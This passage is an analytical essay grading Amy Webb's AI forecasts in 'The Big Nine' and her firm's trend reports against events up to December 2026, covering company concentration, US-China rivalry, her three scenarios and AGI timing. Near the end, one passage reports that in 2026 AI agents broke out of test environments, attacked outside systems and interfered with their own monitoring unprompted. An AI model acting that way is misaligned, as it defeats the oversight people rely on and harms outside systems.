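# How Amy Webb's AI forecasts in "The Big Nine" and the Tech Trends reports have held up

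## What Webb published and how it can be graded

Amy Webb is an American futurist who runs a consulting firm and teaches at New York University's Stern School of Business. She specializes in strategic foresight, which means working out plausible futures to make better decisions now. She was a journalist at the *Wall Street Journal* and *Newsweek* before she started the firm in 2006 as Webbmedia Group, to prepare the news industry for the future. According to the firm's own history, its first annual Tech Trends Report followed in 2008. The firm became the Future Today Institute in 2016, after its work had expanded well beyond the media, and the Future Today Strategy Group (FTSG) in March 2025. Webb (2025) explained in *Our Next Chapter* that the latest name joins foresight and strategy because foresight that has drifted away from everyday strategy may have no practical effect.

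The yearly reports therefore carry three different company names. The eighteenth and last, published in 2025, ran to 1,000 pages and covered 15 industries and technologies. FTSG replaced the series with its *Convergence Outlook* in 2026.

Webb's book on AI, *The Big Nine: How the Tech Titans and Their Thinking Machines Could Warp Humanity*, came out on 5 March 2019. The nine companies are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), IBM and Apple in the United States, and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent in China (Webb, 2019). She calls the American companies the G-MAFIA and the Chinese ones the BAT, after their initials. She had already chosen the same nine in her trends report a year earlier because, according to VentureBeat's *Amy Webb’s The Big Nine predicts the impact of AI* (2019), they had the most control over cloud computing, research, data and the software frameworks that developers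 use.

Webb worried less about the machines than about the pressures on the people building them. In a television interview, PBS's *Author Amy Webb on Her New Book, “The Big Nine”* (2019), she said that the six American companies answer to impatient shareholders and have no time to test for risks, while the three Chinese companies work in step with the Chinese government. She did not portray any of the nine as villains.

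*The Big Nine* has three parts, according to Webb's page for the book. Part I covers what AI is and how the nine companies came to shape it. Part II presents scenarios for the next 50 years. In Part III, Webb proposes remedies, with separate recommendations for governments, the companies and ordinary readers. Most of the checkable claims are in the first two parts.

### Three scenarios and a ranking

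Webb uses "scenario" to mean a story about a possible future that follows from choices people make today. In a 2019 HuffPost interview, *Is The Answer To Facebook Google Amazon, More Facebook Google Amazon?*, she sorted her three scenarios by the quality of those choices. In the optimistic scenario, people make the best decisions available to them, though she warned that the result might not be a wonderful world. In the pragmatic scenario, which she also calls neutral, they look at the evidence and keep the status quo. In the catastrophic scenario, they have the same evidence and make the worst decisions they could. Webb does not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

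When the interviewer asked which scenario was most likely, Webb said it is "mathematically impossible" to work out how the future will turn out. An election is a discrete event that one can model, she said, but the meeting of technology and everyday life involves too many variables. She still ranked the scenarios. She said the optimistic one would probably not happen, because it required countries to coordinate and accept short-term losses, and everybody outside China was going it alone. The other two were much more likely, in her view, and the catastrophic one was becoming more plausible as the United States antagonised China. She gave PBS nearly the same answer, placing the likely outcome somewhere between the pragmatic and catastrophic scenarios.

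The two halves of her answer are compatible, because someone who cannot describe the next fifty years in detail may still have good grounds for thinking one broad course likelier than another. But the ranking is a forecast, and it can turn out wrong. It is also a fairly safe forecast, because if exactly one of the three stories came true, a person who ruled one out at random would be right two times in three.

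### Whether a scenario can be scored

Webb has usually held that being right is not a futurist's job. NYU Stern's *In a podcast interview, Professor Amy Webb addresses key takeaways* (2019) quotes her as saying, "Futurists do not make predictions." In *Futurist Amy Webb on why scenario planning is key*, a later conversation with Schwab and Malleret, she calls predictions brittle and says the aim is to prepare for alternative outcomes. VentureBeat praised *The Big Nine* for taking this approach.

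The objection has considerable merit. The three stories contradict one another, so a grader who treated every event in all of them as a forecast would guarantee a low score. Each event is also conditional. If people never make the decisions that lead to the catastrophe, its absence is not evidence against Webb. She also told PBS that she wrote the bleak scenario to change the path of development. If the warning worked, a grader who treated the scenario as a forecast would mark it wrong.

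Webb has since given up part of this defence. Writing for the World Economic Forum (2024), she concluded that "a scenario is a form of prediction", and complained that foresight teams lose chief executives' attention when they insist they are not predicting. She still held that the goal is better strategy, not being right or wrong. Her firm, FTSG, now answers the question of whether it predicts the future in its *FAQ* by saying that it aims to be "directionally right". A forecast's direction can also be wrong, so this amounts to accepting that others may check the firm's forecasts.

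There is also a precedent for grading a forecast written as a story. AI 2027 is a detailed story of how AI might progress from 2025 through 2027, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, compares its first year with what happened. For claims with numbers, it estimates a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, was 85% by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was predicted to reach $18 billion and reached about $20 billion. Overall, progress on the numerical claims ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. For the rest, the paper comments on the text passage by passage. The same basic method would work for Webb's book, but a single pace figure would not, because she wrote three paths for a different purpose, while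 AI 2027 is one path deliberately filled with checkable claims.

Four things in Webb's scenarios are open to grading in spite of the objection.

- The premises are what Webb took to be true in 2019 and built every story on, above all that nine companies control the development of AI. If a premise fails, it weakens all three scenarios together.
- The common elements are developments that appear in all three scenarios. Since the three cover the best decisions, the worst ones and no change, a development present in each is something Webb expected whatever people chose. It works as an ordinary, unconditional forecast. This fits the way the firm describes its craft in FTSG's *How do we do what we do?*: staff first establish what they can know about the future from trends, then add the uncertainties, and then write the scenarios.
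- The dated events have a year attached, such as the international coalition that Google and Microsoft join by 2023 in the optimistic scenario. One missed event of this kind says little against Webb, who thought that scenario unlikely. Taken together, scenario by scenario, the dated events let a reader judge which story the world has stayed closest to.
- The ranking stands or falls with that last comparison.

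Grading the scenarios for accuracy can't show whether they were useful, because a company may prepare well by rehearsing a future that never happens.

### Why the rules have to be strict

Well-known futurists tend to do badly when an outsider checks their predictions. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu graded people from Wikipedia's list of futurists, which he used to avoid choosing his own targets. He marked their predictions as written. Ray Kurzweil got 4 out of 59, or 7%, on the same list of predictions that his admirers cite when they credit him with 86% accuracy. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% on the part of his 1997 book that Luu read. The best score among the futurists was 10%, for Patrick Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998). John Naisbitt (*Megatrends*) and Alvin Toffler (*Future Shock*) had written too vaguely to be scored fairly. Luu did not grade Webb.

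For contrast, Luu also looked at people with better reputations. Steve Yegge, a programmer who made nine predictions about computing in 2004, got 4.5 right, or 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his bets, mostly by taking the safe side against people who had made rash claims. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s gave no dates in their internal memos, but Luu judged their general picture of the internet's future uncannily good.

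Luu thought the better forecasters knew their subject in depth and reviewed their own misses (Yegge complained that readers had graded him too kindly). The weaker ones applied one or two big ideas to every field with what Luu calls a cocktail party level of understanding. They were also too certain, particularly about exponential curves, and they treated computers as the solution to problems that had little to do with computing.

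His low scores for the futurists are better supported than his explanation of why they did poorly. He admits that he chose the successful forecasters from memory, and people tend to remember forecasters who turned out right. Yegge also made predictions mostly about his own field, and mostly only five to ten years ahead.

Luu's account of how futurists keep their reputations is more directly useful for grading Webb. One trick is to predict vaguely and claim credit for anything similar that happens. The other is to make many predictions and mention only the successes. Someone who gets 20 of 500 predictions right is right only 4% of the time but can still present an impressive list of 20 successes.

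Graders can also inflate a score by rounding up. Luu cites a study in which volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Of all the individual ratings, 12% were "true". Averaging the same ratings for each prediction first leaves only 3 of the 105 predictions, or about 3%, as true.

### The grading procedure

The order of the steps matters, because a grader who already knows the outcomes will be drawn to the claims that suit a verdict.

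The grader should first decide, from the text alone, which chapters, editions and kinds of statement to cover, and then include every claim that qualifies, even the dull ones.

The grader next writes a test for each claim, stating what would count as a hit. This is easiest for the strongest forecasts, which name an event, a threshold and a deadline. If the wording is looser, the grader has to settle on a reading before looking up the outcome. The grader also notes at this stage whether the claim was already true when it was published. The AI Futures Project found one such claim when grading its own scenario, AI 2027, and acknowledged that it was an easy one. Luu likewise found that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be the boring ones.

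Many claims fail at this step because of a single word, such as "may" or "could." Kaku often wrote that something "may" happen, and Luu left those statements out because they are true whether or not it happens. The claim in the subtitle of Webb's book, that thinking machines "could" warp humanity, can't be proved wrong for the same reason.

A forecast without a date can come true on any day but can never be marked wrong, because there is always more time for it to happen. Counting such forecasts only when they come true inflates the hit rate. For example, NYU Stern's description of Webb's book includes the forecast that AI will begin to behave unpredictably within our lifetimes. It gives no year and no standard for unpredictability, so some readers could have called it true already in 2019. If the surrounding chapter or edition gives a date, the grader can use it, provided they also make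 that decision before checking the outcome.

Then the grader looks up what happened and gives one of five grades.

| Grade | When a claim gets it |
|---|---|
| Hit | The event happened as described, by its date |
| Partial | The direction was right, but a stated condition failed, such as the size or the company |
| Miss | The date passed and the event had not happened |
| Not yet due | The date is still ahead |
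| Ungradeable | No outcome would show the claim to be wrong, or the wording leaves the test open |

A forecast still counts as a miss if the event happens late, but the delay is noted. "Not yet due" will be a common grade for the book, because less than a sixth of the fifty years it covers had passed by December 2026.

The last step is to report the number of ungradeable claims next to the hit rate. Suppose a trends report contains 100 claims, 80 of them ungradeable, and 12 of the other 20 are hits. The hit rate is 60%, but it covers only a fifth of the claims. *Situational Awareness*, another long AI forecast, predicted artificial general intelligence (AI as generally capable as a person) by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates 3 of its major predictions as on track, 1 as clearly wrong, 2 as open and 2 as too early to grade. Leaving out the four unsettled predictions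 would raise the share on track from 3 of 8 to 3 of 4. The scorecard also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

### A published record for comparison

A hit rate is hard to interpret without a comparison, and the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, provides one. Since 2018, each edition has ended with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades. Through the 2026 edition, the team had graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% (33 ÷ 69) counting only full hits, or 57% (39.5 ÷ 69) with half credit for each partial.

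The gap between those two figures widens with the number of partials. The forecasts from 2025 produced 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses, which is 20% by the strict count and 45% with half credit. Partials also leave the most room for a grader's judgement, and the team grades its own work. It tells readers to treat the partials with suspicion and prints a justification for every verdict.

Many of the missed forecasts had the right direction but the wrong timing. In 2018 the team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. The forecast was a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Other missed forecasts identified the right trend but named the wrong company.

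The 48% can't serve as a pass mark for Webb, because the team writes forecasts that can be checked within a year and mostly picks unlikely events, whereas she was writing about decades. The breakdown by subject may be more informative. In an analysis of the forecasts from 2018 to 2024 that gave half credit for partly correct ones, the team scored 75% on what the AI industry would do but 38% on both geopolitics and investment, though each of those two groups had only four forecasts. Geopolitics, one of the team's weakest subjects, is also central to Webb's scenarios, which depend heavily on what Washington and Beijing decide.

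## Did nine companies come to control AI?

Webb's premise that nine companies control AI development matters more than any single event in her scenarios. If she picked the wrong companies, she also directed her warnings and remedies at the wrong people.

### Why Webb chose these nine

Control of cloud computing (computing power that customers rent over the internet) was only one of Webb's reasons for choosing the nine. In GZERO Media's *Big Brother is Watching You (And You. And You. And You, Too.)* in 2019, she told the political scientist Ian Bremmer that the nine also held most of the patents and the political capital, attracted the best talent, had the best university partnerships, and had the algorithms, data sets and custom chips. Bremmer asked whether she had considered Samsung or a European company. Webb said there were other players, but that she had left out even Huawei, which people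 often suggested, because it made components for a system that the nine were building.

Webb's argument that shareholders drive the American companies and Beijing the Chinese ones is less clear-cut in the book itself, where she writes of the American companies' "DC and Wall Street masters". In *China and the AI Edge*, an excerpt from the book, she recalls that four thousand Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and that Google then said it would not renew the contract. She thought the relationship between tech companies and the government was the exact opposite in China. In Shanghai, for instance, drivers who honked too much got their tickets through Tencent's WeChat app.

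VentureBeat complained that the book barely imagines a role for Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent and concentrates on the Chinese government instead. If Beijing directs whichever Chinese companies lead, newer ones fit the Chinese half of Webb's argument about as well as those three.

The American half of Webb's forecast has held up best at two companies not on her list, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, became a for-profit public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose besides profit) in October 2025. By June 2026 it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of $852 billion according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Anthropic went public in November 2026. Wall Street's influence has spread, as Webb feared, although Anthropic's founders kept voting control.

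### Where the nine stand in late 2026

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so Google is the only one of Webb's nine companies still building the most advanced AI.

Google also fits Webb's description best. It has its own leading models, called Gemini, as well as its own chips and cloud business. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Google rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it for many of the same corporate customers.

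Microsoft is a giant in AI largely because of OpenAI. Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue, about 11% of its total, in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026. An analysis reported in Corden's *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (2026) attributes around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. Microsoft hedged by putting $5 billion into Anthropic in November 2025, according to IT之家's *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026).

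When Bremmer asked Webb which of the nine was doing the most remarkable work, she chose Amazon, partly for its thinking about biometric data. Amazon's importance in 2026 comes instead from its data centres, its Trainium chips and its shares in other companies. Amazon has its own models, called Nova, but OpenAI (2026) announced in February that it would help develop customised models for Amazon's customer-facing products.

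The other three American companies have fallen further behind. Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023 and set off a wave of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but the best of these now come from China. Apple still had to prove itself in March 2025, when the Future Today Strategy Group's *2025 Tech Trends Report* (2025) described the coming version of its Siri assistant as a "make or break" moment. The group's previous report lists IBM in its 2023 timeline as a founder, with Meta, of an alliance for open and responsible AI, which is a modest role for a company that was supposed to be shaping the technology.

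Of the three Chinese companies, Alibaba and Baidu were still serious AI developers in early 2025. Alibaba had released more than 100 open models in its Qwen 2.5 family. Baidu had its own Kunlun chips and claimed that its Ernie 4.0 model performed as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Tencent's position is less clear. The two-page overview of the field in the 2025 report from Webb's firm leaves out Tencent, Apple and IBM, a third of the Big Nine.

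### The companies missing from the list

When the book appeared in March 2019, OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory little known outside the field. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion later that year and became the lab's exclusive cloud provider, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*. OpenAI was a possible but not obvious choice for Webb's list. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so she could not have included it.

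Nvidia is a more telling omission, because it was already a large company and its chips were already central to AI. The Future Today Institute's *2024 Tech Trends Report* (2024) describes startups and tech giants rushing to buy them by early 2024. Nvidia has since also become one of AI's main funders. It supplied $30 billion of the $110 billion that OpenAI raised in February 2026, as much as the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to Belkhit (2026), in *AWS Secures a Strategic Advantage Through Its Latest OpenAI Partnership Extension*. Webb left out Huawei because it only made components, a reason that would have excluded Nvidia too. But chips turned out to be one of the scarcest resources in AI, and Huawei's Ascend chips are now one of the ways the Chinese industry is responding to American export restrictions.

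The list of companies missing from Webb's nine is longer in China. Webb's firm judged that DeepSeek matched OpenAI's best performance in January 2025 at a fraction of the usual cost. Its 2025 report also names ByteDance, whose Doubao chatbot had won a significant share of the market, and the startups known as the Six Little Tigers: Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI.

In early 2019, it was defensible to say that Webb's nine companies built the leading AI. A reasonable test of whether that still holds is whether most makers of the strongest models are on her list. Only Google is, out of three, so the forecast is a miss. A more generous grader might give it a partial for Google, but Webb gave reasons for choosing these companies over others, so leaving out two of the three leaders counts against the forecast.

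Webb's forecast seems to have gone wrong because she selected companies for what they owned, such as data, patents and computing power. A new lab didn't need to own all of these, because it could rent computing power and raise money from the companies it was about to overtake.

### Do the giants control the labs anyway?

That last point is also the best defence of the premise, and Webb's firm made it in its 2024 report. The firm argued that because AI takes extraordinary resources, the field's biggest names (OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic) are "increasingly hitched" to Microsoft, Google and Amazon. DeepMind is a poor example because Google has owned it since 2014. The claims about OpenAI and Anthropic need closer checking.

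Most of the Anthropic figures below come from its prospectus. The OpenAI figures come from the company's announcement, The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, and Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which relays a July 2026 *Financial Times* report.

| Lab | Backer | Backer's stake | What the lab has agreed to spend on the backer's cloud | Source |
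|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6%, without votes | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Lichtenberg |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4%, without votes | At least about $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Lichtenberg |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Put in $5 billion in November 2025 | $30 billion | IT之家 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 27% | $250 billion | The Next Web |
| OpenAI | Amazon | Roughly 5% | $138 billion, of which $100 billion is over eight years | OpenAI, Insider Monkey |

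The two labs have promised these three companies about $650 billion in all. That sum is only a rough measure, because the contracts began at different times and run for different periods. Anthropic must pay Amazon and Google whether or not it uses the computing capacity.

Anthropic depends on the cloud companies for sales as well as computing. Sales through their marketplaces provided about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and the cloud companies keep a fee on those sales. Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus that these partners can see its prices, may put their own computing needs first, and "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*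 (Rijo, 2026).

Amazon and Google do not control Anthropic in the ordinary sense. They cannot vote their shares, and the seven co-founders keep power through a single share of a special class. Converting all of its notes would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%, but a 12% cap prevents this, and Amazon chose not to waive the cap when Anthropic went public.

OpenAI has meanwhile become less dependent on Microsoft, its early backer. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that its licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs through 2032, is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI may sell its products on any cloud. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and a major shareholder, and still collects a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. But OpenAI has much more bargaining power now that it can take its business elsewhere. Microsoft now depends on OpenAI too, and would lose about a tenth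 of its sales if OpenAI left.

Still, OpenAI took much of its new business to Amazon, another of the nine. Each lab now depends less on any one of these companies but still depends on the group. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google differ from smaller cloud companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave because they also have advantages in data, talent and access to customers. Webb gave a similar list of strengths in 2019.

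The defence covers only three of her nine companies, leaving out Apple, IBM, Meta and the three Chinese firms. Much of the money also now comes from other sources. Amazon's $50 billion was less than half of OpenAI's February round. When Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately alongside its public offering, Nvidia and Google committed $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The chipmaker Broadcom is financing Anthropic's chip rent through $42 billion of notes.

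The claim that a few giants hold what AI needs is therefore partly correct. Control is concentrated in a few companies, most clearly in computing power, but they are not the same group as Webb's nine. The claim was also easy to make, because the same three companies already dominated cloud computing when she wrote.

### The contest between the United States and China

Webb has received more credit for her geopolitical forecasts. In August 2026, *Fortune* presented her as having predicted years earlier the rise of AI and a technological cold war between the United States and China. *Why the AI economy is like a bad dating app* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites *The Big Nine* as evidence for this and describes her as used to being ahead of her time.

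*The Big Nine* correctly forecast the rivalry between the United States and China over AI. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and pressed its allies to do the same. By 2025, Webb's firm was describing a "Digital Cold War" that forced other countries to take sides.

*Fortune*'s praise makes Webb's forecast of a US–China rivalry sound rarer than it was, since many specialists already thought the same. The excerpt from her book cites a Pentagon report, obtained by Reuters in late 2017, warning that Chinese firms were buying stakes in American ones to get at AI with military uses. It also quotes the Chinese government's own plan for AI up to 2030. When Bremmer began their 2019 conversation by calling the Americans and the Chinese the only players that really mattered, Webb agreed. The State of AI Report's 2018 forecast about chips already assumed a US–China trade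 war. Webb did describe the rivalry vividly, and she may well have brought it to readers who hadn't been following it.

Her claims about who would win were bolder. One, based on her firm's modelling in 2017, was that AI had the potential to boost China's economy by 28% by 2035, but the word "potential" makes this claim impossible to grade.

In the same excerpt she wrote that China was "dangerously far ahead of the West". That passage is about AI in warfare, where outsiders have little to measure. But VentureBeat read the book as a whole as saying that China was poised to become the world's unchallenged power in AI, and the catastrophic scenario, which ends in Chinese domination, depends on something like that happening. It has not happened so far. In its 2025 report Webb's firm wrote that China was rapidly closing the gap with the West, which means China was still behind. As of December 2026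 the United States leads narrowly. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest public American models by some months.

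## The three scenarios compared with events up to December 2026

Webb's three scenarios run to 2069, with intermediate dates of 2029 and 2049. In December 2026 the first of these dates was still three years away, so only a few of the events in the scenarios were due. The book gives no probabilities for the scenarios, but in *The future of AI*, an interview from spring 2019, Webb gave the optimistic one a 10% chance, the pragmatic one 50% and the catastrophic one 40%.

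Reviewers tend to combine the two darker scenarios. VentureBeat retells them as a single future, which makes it hard to tell which scenario some of the most memorable details come from.

### The optimistic scenario

In Webb's optimistic scenario, Google, Microsoft and the other big US AI companies (the "G-MAFIA") join a coalition of businesses and democratic governments in 2023. The coalition, called the Global Alliance on Intelligence Augmentation (GAIA), declares AI a public good. According to VentureBeat, the US government spends so much on AI in this scenario that the companies no longer have to obsess over shareholders' demands. The review site Mal Warwick on Books lists GAIA's members as the US government, the major European nations and the G-MAFIA, and says its standards limit how fast AI systems may improve themselves. China chooses to stay out and loses influence. Webb titles her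 section on 2029 "Comfortably Nudged". Later, IBM helps eradicate the common cold, and by 2069 AI has become a guardian of humanity.

Webb also proposed GAIA as a real institution. In Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Amy Webb*, she compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency and wanted it to enforce global norms, audit companies and clean up biased training data. In CXOTalk's *Emerging Technologies 2019*, she said it would not function as a regulator, though enforcing norms and auditing companies sounds a lot like regulation. Both versions put governments and big technology companies in one body, which gives a concrete feature to check for.

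Governments and companies took many steps on AI in 2023, most of them promises. In July, seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. IBM joined in September and Apple in July 2024, by which point all six G-MAFIA companies had signed. The G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. In November, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a British summit that company leaders also attended. In Webb's scenario, China stays away.

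None of this created a body in which democratic governments and the G-MAFIA set standards together, so GAIA is a miss. Giving Webb partial credit for the summits would mean counting something merely similar to what she described, which is one of the tricks Luu warned about.

The closest equivalent to GAIA is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, three years later than in Webb's scenario. The signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web reported that they committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, whereas Webb's coalition had the American government and American companies at its centre.

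Her picture of public funding was less accurate. OpenAI's private funding round in February 2026 raised many times what the US government spends on civilian AI research in a year.

### The pragmatic scenario

In this story people acknowledge AI's problems but make only minor changes, because nobody will accept short-term losses. They also ignore China's plans, and American companies keep rushing products to market. Mal Warwick on Books describes automation eliminating waves of middle managers as well as labourers, while China comes to dominate robotics, new energy, genomics and aviation. Webb's heading for 2049 is "And Then There Were Five", which suggests that few companies are left. By 2069 the country has become the "Digitally Occupied States of America", where China can control people's banks, health care and refrigerators.

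The details about particular companies come from VentureBeat:

- Google, Apple and Amazon lock people's personal data inside their own operating systems, which creates a digital caste system.
- Amazon never repeats the success of its Echo speaker and joins Apple in the 2020s to create a common operating system called Applezon.
- Chief AI officers run large corporations.
- Amazon ends up owning low-income public housing in the United States.

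At least one of these events may belong to the catastrophic scenario instead, because the passage on Amazon and Apple is in the catastrophic chapter of Webb's book (pages 215 to 219). The events can still be compared with what has happened.

The predicted merger of Apple and Amazon into "Applezon" has three years left to happen, but there is no sign of it. When Apple turned to a rival for help with AI, it chose Google, agreeing in January 2026 to use Gemini models for a new version of Siri. Webb had also described a different future to GZERO Media, in which poorer households use Amazon's devices and richer ones use Apple's, which would require the two companies to remain separate.

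The data lock-in was easy to forecast. Webb told GZERO Media that she already avoided most Apple products because they were so locked down. But since 2024, European law has required the largest platforms to let users take their data elsewhere.

VentureBeat gives no year for the chief AI officers or the housing, so 2029 is a reasonable deadline. Many large companies have created the post, and in 2024 the White House told federal agencies to do the same, but chief executives still run the companies. In 2021, Amazon set up a $2 billion fund to provide loans and grants for affordable homes near its offices. Amazon therefore pays for housing, as Webb imagined, but it is not the landlord of America's public housing.

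China's industrial rise has partly matched the scenario. China makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels, and its factories installed over half of all new industrial robots in 2024, but Boeing and Airbus still lead in aviation. The evidence on jobs is less clear. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That shortfall affects people starting their careers, whereas the scenario describes mass layoffs of middle managers.

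The choices people have made match this scenario more closely than the other two. Governments know about the risks but have mostly responded with voluntary promises, while companies race each other. The big exception is China, which Washington ignores in the scenario but has in fact targeted with chip restrictions.

### The catastrophic scenario

In this scenario, people miss every warning. They keep buying the latest gadgets and handing over their data, and the small group that builds AI never becomes more diverse.

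The first attacks Webb describes look like product faults. Lights go off at random, smart glasses fail and satellites veer off course. Americans blame Google, Apple and Amazon until experts trace the problems to China. According to VentureBeat, China also builds an AGI that controls most of the world's population, though Mal Warwick on Books places such control in the pragmatic scenario. By 2069 resources are running out, and China builds a superintelligence "to exterminate the populations of America and our allies". Business Post's *A tech expert’s dire warnings of a bleak dystopian future* describes the weapon as a virus designed with AI, while Lifeclub's *The Big Nine Summary and Review* describes it as hacked nanobots inside people's bodies.

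The ending is not due for 43 years, and China does not lead in AI. The attacks on everyday infrastructure are easier to compare with the present. In February 2024, American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had got into energy, water and transport networks, apparently so they could disrupt them in a conflict. The hackers hid their traffic by sending it through hijacked home and office routers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its model Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations.

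Webb told PBS that countries would fight future wars in code, and both cases support that general expectation. But Volt Typhoon used fairly ordinary hacking methods, and neither campaign caused a power outage.

### The personal data record

The clearest common element of the three scenarios is the personal data record (PDR). Webb defines it as a "single unifying ledger that includes all of the data we create" online, plus records of school, work, legal matters, finances, travel, dating, health and shopping (Goodreads, *The Big Nine Quotes*). She called it a "probable near-term outcome" of AI.

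The stories differ in how much power a person's record gives others. Webb recommends that people own their records and be able to move them between companies. In the catastrophic story, according to Mal Warwick on Books, an AI system marks people down in their records for skipping a weekly sauna.

No record could contain all of a person's data, so a reasonable test would require only that, by the end of 2029, a company or government use a single record combining at least six of the eight kinds of data for most adults in the United States or China. The 2029 deadline is a generous reading of "near-term".

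Webb thought China was already piloting PDRs through its social credit system. Her book excerpt describes the city of Rongcheng, which gave each of its 740,000 adults 1,000 points, added 30 for a heroic act and took away 5 for running a traffic light. But Rongcheng was a local experiment and later made its scores voluntary. China has no nationwide score for individuals. Its social credit system is a patchwork of government files, largely about whether companies and people obey regulations and pay their debts. The best-known penalty bars people who defy court judgments from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets. Zhima Credit, which Webb also cited, is a private scheme from Alibaba's affiliate Ant and works more like a loyalty programme.

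China's closest match for a PDR is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system that combines data on people's movements, phones and households to pick out suspects. It is oppressive, but it covers only the Xinjiang region.

In the United States, data brokers come closer to the breadth of data that Webb described. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2014 that one broker held 3,000 data segments on nearly every American consumer, though privacy law keeps most medical records out of brokers' files. The report came out five years before the book, so brokers are poor evidence of Webb's foresight.

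Digital identity schemes usually resemble PDRs only superficially. India's Aadhaar number identifies more than a billion people to banks, tax offices and welfare agencies, but these keep separate databases. A 2024 EU law gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer digital wallets for documents such as diplomas and driving licences. The holder decides what to share, and the provider may not combine the data with information from other services unless the holder asks.

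Chatbots may get closer than any of these. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations, in which people discuss their work, money, health and love lives. In January 2026 OpenAI began letting American users connect their medical records. These memories are patchy and depend on what each user chooses to share. Webb's definition also requires a single ledger, which is less necessary when a chatbot can consult someone's email, calendar and health files.

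Nothing passes the test for a PDR, so the forecast counts as not yet due. It would already count as a miss if "near-term" meant five years.

### AGI and the source of danger

Lifeclub, a summary site, reports that Webb expected AGI in the 2040s and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any person, by 2070. A summary is weak evidence for the book's exact wording, but the dates fit what Webb told CXOTalk in 2019, that fundamental change would come over five to seven decades.

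AI has moved much faster than that. Lifeclub's examples of what AGI might do are medical research and speaking in meetings with a human-like voice, and AI systems can already do much of both. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. But AI's abilities remain uneven. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, without human help.

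Whether such systems already count as AGI depends on the definition. Webb's forecast of the 2040s is not yet due, but it looks too late. It would be right only if AI remained short of general human ability for at least another thirteen years, which would take a sharp slowdown. Webb still expected AGI sooner than most specialists did. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by about 2061.

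The scenarios are also less accurate about where the danger would come from. Webb told PBS that she was a little concerned about weaponised AI, but much more about people slowly losing control over their own decisions. In her story, a government orders the mass killing. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke out of test environments, attacked outside systems and interfered with their own monitoring without anyone telling them to.

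Webb had considered that machines might act on their own. She forecast unpredictable AI, and she said on Voices in AI that a machine can have agency without consciousness and that some systems had already replaced human strategies with their own. But machines acting on their own don't cause the disasters in her scenarios. Her diagnosis of companies that put speed before safety explains the 2026 incidents better than her stories about China do.

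### The warning about regulation

In 2019 Webb told HuffPost that the regulation facing the big American companies over "the next couple of years" could be "incredibly damaging". She saw American regulation as punitive and Chinese regulation as pushing everyone forward in a particular direction.

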